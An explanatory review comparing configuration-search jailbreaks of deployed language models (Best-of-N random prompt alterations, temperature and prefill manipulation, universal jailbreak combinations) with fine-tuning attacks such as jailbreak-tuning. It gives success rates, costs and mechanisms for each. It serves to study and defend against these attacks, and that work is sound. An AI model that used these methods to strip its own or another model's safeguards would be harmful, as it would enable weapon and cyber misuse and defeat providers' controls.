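# Searching prompts and settings to weaken the safety of deployed AI models, compared with fine-tuning

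## What an attacker can change without touching the weights

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and some people look for ways around these refusals. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on chosen examples until it stops refusing, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In a configuration search, an attacker leaves the weights alone and tries many combinations of standing instructions, settings that control randomness, and text formats, keeping the ones that draw fewer refusals. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes both as "misuse enablement", meaning attacks that aim to get around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system.

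### From request to answer

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software called a chat template produces that sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, describes how. The template takes a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and joins them with control tokens that show where each message begins and whose it is. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first, followed by the user's message. The template then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Formats differ even between models built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B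 share one but use different markers, and either performs far worse with the wrong ones.

Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as NIST notes, so only the markers and the model's training separate a developer's rule from a user's attempt to override it. Anyone who controls the template can also write the opening of the assistant's answer, which the model then continues as its own text. This technique, called prefill, has ordinary uses, such as making a model reply in a fixed data format.

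To continue the sequence, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature $T$ sets how sharply they differ:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over all tokens. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer ends.

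Suppose a model has only three candidates for the first token of its answer to a harmful request. "Sorry" begins a refusal, and the other two begin something else.

| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 5 | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| "The" | 2 | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| "It" | 1 | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The tokens rank the same at both temperatures, but the chance of drawing a token other than "Sorry" rises from about 6% to about 26%. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

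Real refusals are harder to break than this, because an answer that opens differently can still be a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against high-temperature sampling on seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They looked closely at one, Qwen2.5-7B, on requests that it refuses under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, 43% of its sampled answers differed from the greedy answer within the first four tokens, but about half of those were still refusals.

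Two more settings shorten the list of candidate tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to p. The same top-p and temperature can produce different behaviour on different services, depending on which one the service applies first. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, Google's service applies top-k first, then top-p, then temperature. With a top-p of 0.9, that order would leave "Sorry" as the only candidate in the example above, whatever the temperature. A system that applied a temperature of 2 before top-p would keep "The" as a candidate too.

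Raising the temperature can also garble the model's answers, and a garbled answer is useless to an attacker even though it isn't a refusal. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of the answers as garbled at temperature 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0.

### Refusal as a learned probability

Developers first train a model to predict text from the internet, then adjust it with example answers and with rewards based on human preferences. Refusals come mostly from that second stage, which makes them likely in some contexts. The sampling procedure has no rule for refusing, so a refusal has a probability like any other output. A provider may also run a separate safety classifier that blocks requests or answers.

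*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, explains that training a model to refuse a harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse related prompts, roughly in proportion to their similarity by the network's internal measure. In the early and middle phases of safety training, the probability of refusing normal prompts rose to about 10%. By the same logic, a harmful request that looks unlike the training examples, because of its wording or the text around it, should be less likely to be refused. Searches over system prompts and formats try to exploit this.

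Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training in Llama and Gemma models of that period had changed the probabilities of the first few answer tokens much more than those of later ones. Evidence from newer models suggests that whether a model refuses is largely determined slightly earlier, before the answer begins. Howard and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. It predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal on all seven models (an AUROC of 0.992 or more, where 1 is perfect). If that holds generally, the text of the prompt mostly determines whether the model refuses, and the sampling settings act on the remaining uncertainty.

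An attacker can still change sampling settings such as the temperature and random seed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. On average, 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Answers at temperature 0 should be identical, and Larsen attributes the changes there to rounding differences in the hardware and to the judge, which sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

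### Three levels of access

How many of these settings an attacker controls depends on where the model runs and on what its owner allows.

With a hosted interface, the provider keeps the model on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. This is black-box access, meaning customers can see the outputs but not the weights. The term can cover interfaces that reveal different amounts, but *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) reserves it for those that return only the output and calls those that also return probabilities grey-box. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its developer interfaces, lists controls that include developer instructions, a temperature from 0 to 2, top-p, a bias on the logits of chosen tokens, log probabilities (the model's numerical scores for candidate tokens) and up to 128 answers per request. According to the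 page, support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Other current models expose fewer controls. Claude Fable 5 runs only at its default temperature, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, and Claude Fable 5.1 rejects prefill, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

Local inference means running a downloaded model on one's own hardware. An attacker who does this without changing the weights is still only searching over configurations, but can change every setting without being monitored.

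| Setting | Hosted interface | Local inference |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Open to developers | Open |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Some of them, within limits that vary by model | Any value |
| Answers per request | Up to 128 at OpenAI | As many as the hardware can produce |
| Log probabilities | Up to 20 candidates per token at OpenAI, where the model supports it | All tokens |
| Chat template | Fixed by the provider | Open |
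| Prefill | Depends on provider and model | Open, including the model's reasoning |
| Safety classifier | The provider's decision | None, unless the user installs one |

An attacker who can train the model can also change its weights. This does not require downloading them, since some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface while the provider still controls the sampling settings and any classifiers. NIST makes the same distinction between "query access", which varies with how much the attacker can control generation and how detailed the returned information is, and "model control", the power to modify parameters through a fine-tuning service or open weights.

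*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access differently, sorting what outside safety testers are given into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Its grey-box level includes control of sampling, access to log probabilities, and fine-tuning on custom data. That grouping makes sense for deciding how much to entrust to an evaluator, but it is unhelpful for comparing search with fine-tuning because it puts both at the same level.

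### Counting refusals and successes

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt yields an answer that a judge considers harmful. The judge may be a human or a machine, and either can be wrong. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate is roughly one minus the refusal rate. With many attempts, a model can refuse most of them and still have a high attack success rate, because one harmful answer per request is enough.

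Take a model that refuses 95% of the time, on every one of 100 harmful requests. An attacker who tries each request once gets about five answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

and for $p = 0.05$ and $K = 50$ this comes to 92%. The refusal rate is 95% and the attack success rate is 92%, and both are correct descriptions of the same model. Methods such as Best-of-N, which sends up to N randomly altered copies of a request until one gets through, rely on this arithmetic.

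The result depends heavily on the assumption that every request has the same $p$, which cannot be checked from the refusal rate alone. Suppose instead that the model never answers 90 of 100 requests and answers the other 10 half the time. The refusal rate is still 95%, but fifty attempts at each request succeed on only 10% of the requests, and a thousand attempts would do no better.

Measured models fall somewhere between. Howard and colleagues found that a single sample at temperature 2 preserved 91.9% of greedy-decoding refusals on average. If the other 8.1% were coherent non-refusals spread evenly over the prompts, ten samples would include at least one for about 57% of prompts. The observed share was 14.5% to 38.2%, depending on the model, and 3.2% to 17.2% at temperature 1. Part of the gap arises because garbled text counts as a lost refusal in the single-sample figure but not as a coherent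 non-refusal in the ten-sample figures. The rest suggests that non-refusals are concentrated on certain prompts. None of these figures is strictly an attack success rate, since the refused prompts included some harmless ones and a non-refusal need not be harmful.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that varying the decoding settings succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method that optimises a string of characters. But the first figure came from 392 sampled answers per request and the second from one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

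Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 samples from each of 49 decoding configurations. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% in every configuration except those with the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small value, which repeated attempts can turn into a success. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the effect of repetition is arithmetic and does not depend on the model's age.

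### The point in dispute

People who accept all of this still disagree about where the danger lies. Some think searching prompts and settings is enough, because if most harmful requests have some small chance of an answer, a patient attacker with a modest budget doesn't need to train anything. Others think fine-tuning matters more, because it can remove the tendency to refuse, so the model answers at the first attempt. A third view is that the provider's controls decide the outcome, since the provider of a hosted model chooses which settings exist, how many attempts an account may make and whether anyone can train the model at all. That argument is much weaker when the weights are available for download.

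## The view that cheap repeated search is enough

A developer has to make the model refuse a harmful request however it is worded and every time a response is sampled, while an attacker only has to find one failure. People who think repeated search is enough see little reason for an attacker to fine-tune a model when searching requires only an account and some money.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The paper's method needs only black-box access, with no training or log probabilities. The attacker needs no skill at writing prompts, because a short program makes all the changes to the prompt at random.

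### Alter, send, judge, repeat

The program starts with a plainly worded harmful request and makes small random changes to the text, such as scrambled letters or stray capitals, that leave it readable to a person. It sends the altered text to the model, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the program returns to the original request, makes new random changes and tries again. It stops at the first harmful answer or after N attempts.

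Each attempt is independent of the others, so the program doesn't learn from refusals. This makes the search wasteful, but it also lets an attacker send thousands of attempts at the same time.

Hughes and colleagues took 159 direct requests from HarmBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare attacks. They left out requests about copyright and those that depend on accompanying text. They tried each request up to 10,000 times on each of eight text models, at temperature 1, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

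A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would almost certainly record at least one false success in 10,000 tries. To guard against this, the program ignored answers that were very short or mostly repeated the request, and the team then read every flagged answer by hand.

The hand check probably lowered some of the measured success rates. The program stopped at the first answer that the judge flagged, so if a reader later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even if most of its attempts were unused. Hughes and colleagues say this is why success levels off on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at high numbers of attempts.

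### Success rates and cost in 2024

A single unaltered request almost never worked on the stronger models. The success rate was 0.6% (one request out of 159) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 10,000 altered attempts, the rates were 78% and 50%, respectively. The table gives success rates and costs for the six commercial models in the cost analysis.

| Model | Success after 100 attempts | Cost | Success after 10,000 attempts | Cost |
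|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | $3 | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | $13 | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $9 | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | $14 | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | $22 | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | $34 | 50% | $3,428 |

On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the search's successes came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. The first 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost about $9 and got answers to half the requests. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 cost another $779 and raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. The case for cheap search is therefore strongest for an attacker who is satisfied with answers to about half of the requests, or who has many requests and doesn't care which ones succeed.

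Hughes and colleagues do not state whether these sums cover one request or all 159. If $9 buys 100 attempts at a single request, each attempt costs about 9 cents, and running the whole set would cost about $1,400. If $9 covers the whole set, each attempt costs about a twentieth of a cent. The difference matters a lot to someone budgeting a large test, but less to an attacker with one request, who pays at most $9 for 100 tries either way.

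Real costs could be even lower. The listed cost for 10,000 attempts is exactly 100 times the cost for 100, so it seems to include attempts that the program would have skipped after an early success. The judge also accounts for about 95% of the total on the cheapest models. Without it, 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini would cost around 16 cents. An attacker who used a cheaper judge would avoid most of the judging cost.

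The search also worked on models with extra protection, though less well. Circuit breaking is a training method meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. The search succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model with this protection, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The rate was only 5% for Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, but it rose to 67% after the team rewrote the system prompt.

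Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, resisted the method somewhat better than ordinary ones. In a reply under the announcement post, also called *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a member of the team put the success rate on OpenAI's o1-mini at 69.2% after 3,000 attempts, based on a quick manual inspection, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o-mini. In the NeurIPS version, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) list reasoning models like o1 among the defences the method gets around.

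The same loop works on images, by changing fonts and backgrounds, and on sound, by changing pitch and speed. With up to 7,200 attempts, success rates on GPT-4o were 56% for images of the request, 71% for spoken versions and 87% for text.

### What the alterations contribute

Best-of-N varies both the text of the request and the random draw of the answer. If the random draw alone explained its success, an attacker could do just as well by resending the same request. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each request 500 times without altering it.

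After 500 attempts at temperature 1, requests with altered text had succeeded on 23% of the set for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% for GPT-4o, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rates for unaltered requests. (These figures come from the cost table. The running text appears to swap the figures for Claude and GPT-4o.) At temperature 0, resending an unaltered request achieved almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, as expected when the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

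The team then kept the alterations and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. Success after 10,000 attempts fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. Hughes and colleagues call the difference surprisingly small, which is fair for most of the models. But the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was only 50% at temperature 1, so it fell by more than half.

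Even so, the attack doesn't depend on controlling the temperature. When a provider fixes this setting, as with Claude Fable 5, the attacker can still create variation by changing the text.

In a third test, the team checked whether successful prompts keep working. They sent each altered prompt that had drawn a harmful answer another 100 times.

| Model | Harmful answers when resent at temperature 1 | At temperature 0 |
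|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The rows in Hughes and colleagues' table average 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. They report averages of 30% in their text and of 32% and 47% in a caption, and the 47% is especially hard to reconcile with the table. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever, so few had success rates close to the averages.

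Hughes and colleagues take the low reliability as a sign that the method exploits randomness and doesn't discover dependable ways past a refusal. Their numbers also allow a more mixed explanation. Most alterations probably have little effect on the chance of a harmful answer, while a few raise it greatly, and the search continues until it hits one of those. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half the requests were still unanswered after 250 altered attempts, which implies a chance of about 0.3% per attempt for a request in the middle of the range. Yet the prompts that did succeed on this model worked again 46% of the time. The comparison is rough because the 46% also covers easy requests, but the gap is too wide for sampling luck alone to explain.

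Nobody has found a rule for predicting which alterations work. The team saw no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. When they showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, the models couldn't describe a difference either. A provider that blocked every successful prompt it found would therefore gain little, because the next search would probably end on a different one. The attacker also has to start the search again for each request, because success on one doesn't help predict what will work on the next.

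Some requests are consistently harder than others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The number of attempts for a given request still often varied by a factor of ten or more between runs. An attacker can therefore guess which requests will be difficult but can't predict with much confidence how many attempts any one of them will take.

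### How favourable the conditions were

Hughes and colleagues defined success broadly, counting an answer if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if that information was incomplete. They chose this standard because fragments can also be misused, and they describe most of the successes as comprehensive. A stricter standard would still lower the success rates, but they did not measure by how much.

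They also switched off the optional safety filter in Google's interface for the Gemini models, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. This assumption is sensible where the customer controls the filter. The Gemini results therefore reflect only the models' own refusals, without a protection that some deployed products would have had.

The dollar figures cover only the model and the judge. An attacker who sends thousands of garbled requests for help with a crime may lose the account, and the figures don't include the cost of replacing it. Losing the account may not matter to someone who needs 100 attempts, but it could easily matter more than the price of the answers to someone who needs 10,000.

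All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would respond now.

### Later tests on smaller models

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of text alterations on 159 HarmBench requests. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 89% or 93% on GPT-4.1-mini and 88% or 98% on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on which of two automatic judges scored the answers. These rates are as high as those from 2024, though no one checked the flagged answers by hand. GPT-4.1-mini came out in April 2025 and was a small model even then.

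They also compared random alteration with two more sophisticated attacks, and the results were mixed. One attack used a model trained to write strings of text that break refusals. On GPT-4.1-mini, it beat random alteration when each had a single attempt, but random alteration overtook it by the fifteenth attempt and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000. This supports the idea that many attempts can make up for a less sophisticated method.

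The other competing method was a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests in varied ways. It reached 84% on GPT-4.1-mini in 20 attempts and nearly 100% in 1,000. Repeating a good method takes far fewer attempts than repeating a crude one. Hughes and colleagues found the same when they combined their alterations with an opening text designed to weaken refusals. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combination took 218 attempts to match what the alterations alone achieved in 6,000.

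Open-weight models remain vulnerable to plain repetition. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes Best-of-N experiments on mid-sized open-weight models, in which budgets of around 10,000 attempts were enough to get past refusals on most requests. The paper disputes the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted to the growth in success, but it confirms that success grows with repetition.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an even simpler method, sending unchanged requests repeatedly to locally run models at the software's standard temperature. The success rate was 100% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, 50% according to a stricter model judge, and about 42% in an informal reading by people. By that last estimate, roughly two in five requests were refused on one attempt and got a harmful answer on a later one. The researchers leave open how much of this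 reflects a real tendency to answer and how much is incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as a success, but their manual estimate suggests that a real tendency plays some part.

### Tests on leading models in 2026

The strongest hosted models have been tested this way less often, at least in public. *Escaping Alignment* reports that running Best-of-N on frontier models would have exceeded the team's computing budget and broken the providers' terms of service, though a criminal would ignore those terms. The main independent tests from 2026 use related methods and suggest that whether repeated search is enough now depends heavily on the model.

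Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) came closest to a configuration search in *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which act on the system prompt, the user's message and other parts of the input, and can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. In July 2026 they drew 1,000 combinations at random, had experts assemble 500 more, and tried them on four leading models with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

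They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as combinations that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Such a combination is more useful to an attacker than a Best-of-N success because it works on new requests without a new search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
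|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The claim that cheap search is enough was well supported for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok, and in the cyber domain alone the estimated cost dropped to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took expertise to build, though many of its techniques came from public forums and code repositories.

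Expertise made the search much more productive. More than three quarters of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok. But across the two weaker models, experts did best in almost exactly the same domains as random search. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts were exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence against cheap universal jailbreaks of this kind, but weaker evidence against repeated search in general. A combination that worked on half the requests in a domain would not count, and neither would a single harmful answer after hundreds of refusals, which is all that Best-of-N needs. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and they point out that someone refused by one model can try another. If several models can give equally dangerous help, an attacker only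 has to search the one with the weakest safeguards.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests to look for individual successes on three Anthropic models. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. On two of the models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Franco tried every request in six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play framings. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%), and Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

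Franco concludes that disguise alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. That is true for someone who makes six attempts, but these rates don't show what would happen with thousands. If every attempt had the same 0.04% chance, independently of the others, 1,000 attempts would succeed on about 30% of requests and 10,000 on about 97%. Those figures are upper limits, because the successes are almost certainly concentrated on a few requests. The true share could be anywhere from a fraction of a percent upwards, and only a test with many more attempts per request would narrow the range.

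Rewriting the request in response to the model's replies worked far better than fixed disguises. In the strongest version, an attacking model wrote several rewordings, an automatic scorer rated the replies, and the attacking model developed the most promising rewordings for up to three rounds. This method succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to the newer Fable 5.1. On both Fable models, just over half of the successes came in the first round. This fits the early gains in the Best-of-N results and suggests that wording matters more against these models than the number of tries, although three rounds are too few to judge what a much longer search would add.

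The simplest attack that Franco tried on both models, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback, worked on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of requests to its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic's own tests also support this view. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. In tests of single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Even a small rise in this rate helps an attacker who repeats requests, because doubling a small chance of success halves the average number of attempts needed. Anthropic also reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

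## The view that fine-tuning is the graver threat

An attacker who gets one answer by repeated search usually has to search again for the next one. Fine-tuning takes more work at the start, but afterwards the model answers most harmful requests at the first attempt. People who consider fine-tuning the graver threat also expect it to keep working as refusal training improves, because the attacker trains the refusals away instead of looking for gaps in them.

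Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that a developer who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which has the same abilities but will use them for any purpose. In their view, a company that stopped every prompt attack could still be exposed through its fine-tuning service. Most of the team works at FAR.AI, which also runs the AI Security Leaderboard.

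### Why a few examples are enough

The best-known early result dates from 2023. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current model, on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Their summary, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that the model began to answer a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and bomb-making instructions, although the training had covered neither. Ten examples also overrode many of the safeguards in Meta's Llama-2-Chat.

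Ten fine-tuning examples are too few to teach a model to write malware. The model had already learned how from its original training text, and safety training had only made it unlikely to use that knowledge when asked. Stanford HAI's brief also concludes that fine-tuning mostly removes a restraint and adds no new behaviour.

The restraint also weakens for requests outside the training data, because every request passes through the same weights. Let $r(x)$ be the model's probability of refusing a request $x$. A training step that lowers this probability changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla r(x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla r(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the refusal. For some other request $x'$, which the training never included, the probability of refusal changes by approximately

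$$\Delta r(x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla r(x)\cdot\nabla r(x')$$

If the two refusals depend on the same weights in the same way, the product of the gradients is large and positive, so teaching the model to answer one request makes it more willing to answer the other. If they depended on separate weights, the product would be close to zero, and an attacker would need examples of every kind of request. (This is a simplification. Real training raises the probability of a particular answer, which lowers the probability of a refusal indirectly.)

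The ten-example result suggests that the refusals of 2023 models depended largely on shared weights. Howard and colleagues found that a simple classifier can predict a refusal from a model's internal state, which is consistent with the same being true of newer open-weight models but doesn't prove it.

The same spillover can affect customers who mean no harm. The 2023 team found that training on popular, benign datasets also weakened safety, though less than training on harmful ones. They also built datasets of 10 to 100 examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and were meant to make the model more responsive to users. Training on these was enough to make it answer a broad range of harmful requests. A provider that only checks training data for harmful text will therefore miss some attacks.

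### Training a model on a jailbreak

In a simple fine-tuning attack, which Murphy and colleagues call raw harm tuning, the training data pairs harmful requests with full answers. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker also adds a jailbreak to those requests, then uses the same jailbreak text when prompting the finished model. Training makes the model especially susceptible to that text.

In *Illusory Safety*, early results published by FAR.AI in February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from DeepSeek. Before jailbreak-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterward, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. The team tried more than 30 versions of the attack on the DeepSeek model, and seven of them got it to answer even the request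 it refused most often.

The full study covered nine hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but two were only partially tested because of cost. The newest was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The main experiments used 100 harmful training examples. Training jobs on the hosted models cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Murphy and colleagues say that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in total, including ten minutes of engineering work.

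They scored the results with StrongREJECT, a public test with 60 harmful requests in six categories. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether each response is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and refusals get 0. The average score differs from an attack success rate because 0.8 could mean that the model answered 80% of requests perfectly or all of them slightly less well.

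Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples, with nothing added to the requests, produced a score of about 0.35. Adding a harmless style instruction to the requests, both in training and in use, raised the score to 0.7 or more, even though such text does not get past refusals when used as an ordinary prompt. The most effective additions were jailbreaks that exploit the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. These scored above 0.8 and gave the highest result on nearly every model.

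The attack needed fewer harmful examples than the main experiments used. Ten examples could be enough to remove almost all refusals, depending on the training settings, in tests on two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Jailbreak-tuning had its largest advantage over raw harm tuning when harmful examples or training time were scarce. With plenty of both, all the attacks approached the maximum score.

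Newer models were sometimes easier to attack. Making all of the training examples harmful, instead of a small share, raised the score by around 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash but by only 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is probably because the small share had already brought the newer model close to the maximum.

### How prompting compares with tuning

The jailbreaks had limited effect on models that the team had not trained. They had more effect on models that had gone through raw harm tuning, and the most on models whose training had also included the same jailbreak.

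Murphy and colleagues also tried six prompt attacks from other papers, including Best-of-N. These scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the best fine-tuning attacks scored 0.8 or more.

This comparison shows that fine-tuning is more effective per attempt, which matters to someone with many requests. It provides little evidence about an attacker who is willing to repeat a prompt, because the team ran each attack only once. They did this to treat prompt-based and tuned attacks consistently, but Best-of-N relies on repetition. A fair comparison would give each method the same budget, including training, and count the useful answers it produced.

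The study also found that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts tended to make stronger tuning attacks, even when the team excluded jailbreaks that had scored zero as prompts. Someone could therefore search for a strong prompt, which takes few resources, and then train a model on it. Defenders could also use jailbreaks' strength as prompts to decide which tuning attacks to guard against first. If this is right, configuration search and fine-tuning are partly complementary, and a developer that leaves prompt weaknesses unfixed may also be making its fine-tuning service easier to attack.

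The evidence for this link is limited. Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points, particularly for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts. Their tests on GPT-4 also include a counterexample. When training was mild enough that fine-tuning on harmful data alone left the model refusing 95% of requests, adding a jailbreak cut refusals to 52%, but adding harmless-sounding text cut them to 39% and produced a higher harmfulness score (0.46 against 0.36). Because the harmless-sounding text does nothing as a prompt, strength as a prompt can't be the only thing that matters in fine-tuning.

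Nobody has fully explained why adding text to the training requests helps so much. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues suggested that the added text concentrates the training on one weak point, while raw harm tuning spreads its effect more widely. That would explain why jailbreak-tuning works well with few examples, but it is less obvious why meaningless or harmless text should mark a weak point.

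### Does the tuned model keep its abilities?

The "evil twin" argument holds only if the tuned model is as capable as the original. To check this, the team gave four OpenAI models 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three of the models did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, did worse after every kind of fine-tuning.

That supports the claim for most of the models, but only for general knowledge. StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is detailed and fluent, but not whether it is correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions for making a weapon could score close to 1. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and call for better tests of harmful ability, which are hard to publish because they could also serve as instructions.

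In one of the February experiments, the score was misleading. A version of the tuned DeepSeek model scored 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, so it looked like the best attack. When the team read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning before it answered and that its answers were much worse. They instead reported a version with a lower score, after checking by hand that its answers were typically detailed.

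The study therefore gives strong evidence that fine-tuning could remove refusals from the hosted models of 2024 and early 2025. It gives weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models would help criminals as much as the originals help other users.

### Screening by providers

A company that hosts a model sees the training data before training and can test the result before the customer uses it. According to *Direct preference optimization*, OpenAI's guide to one of its training methods, the company tests each tuned model in 13 categories of harm, such as hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many responses in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. There is no separate category for weapons or cyberattacks, which presumably fall under illegal acts.

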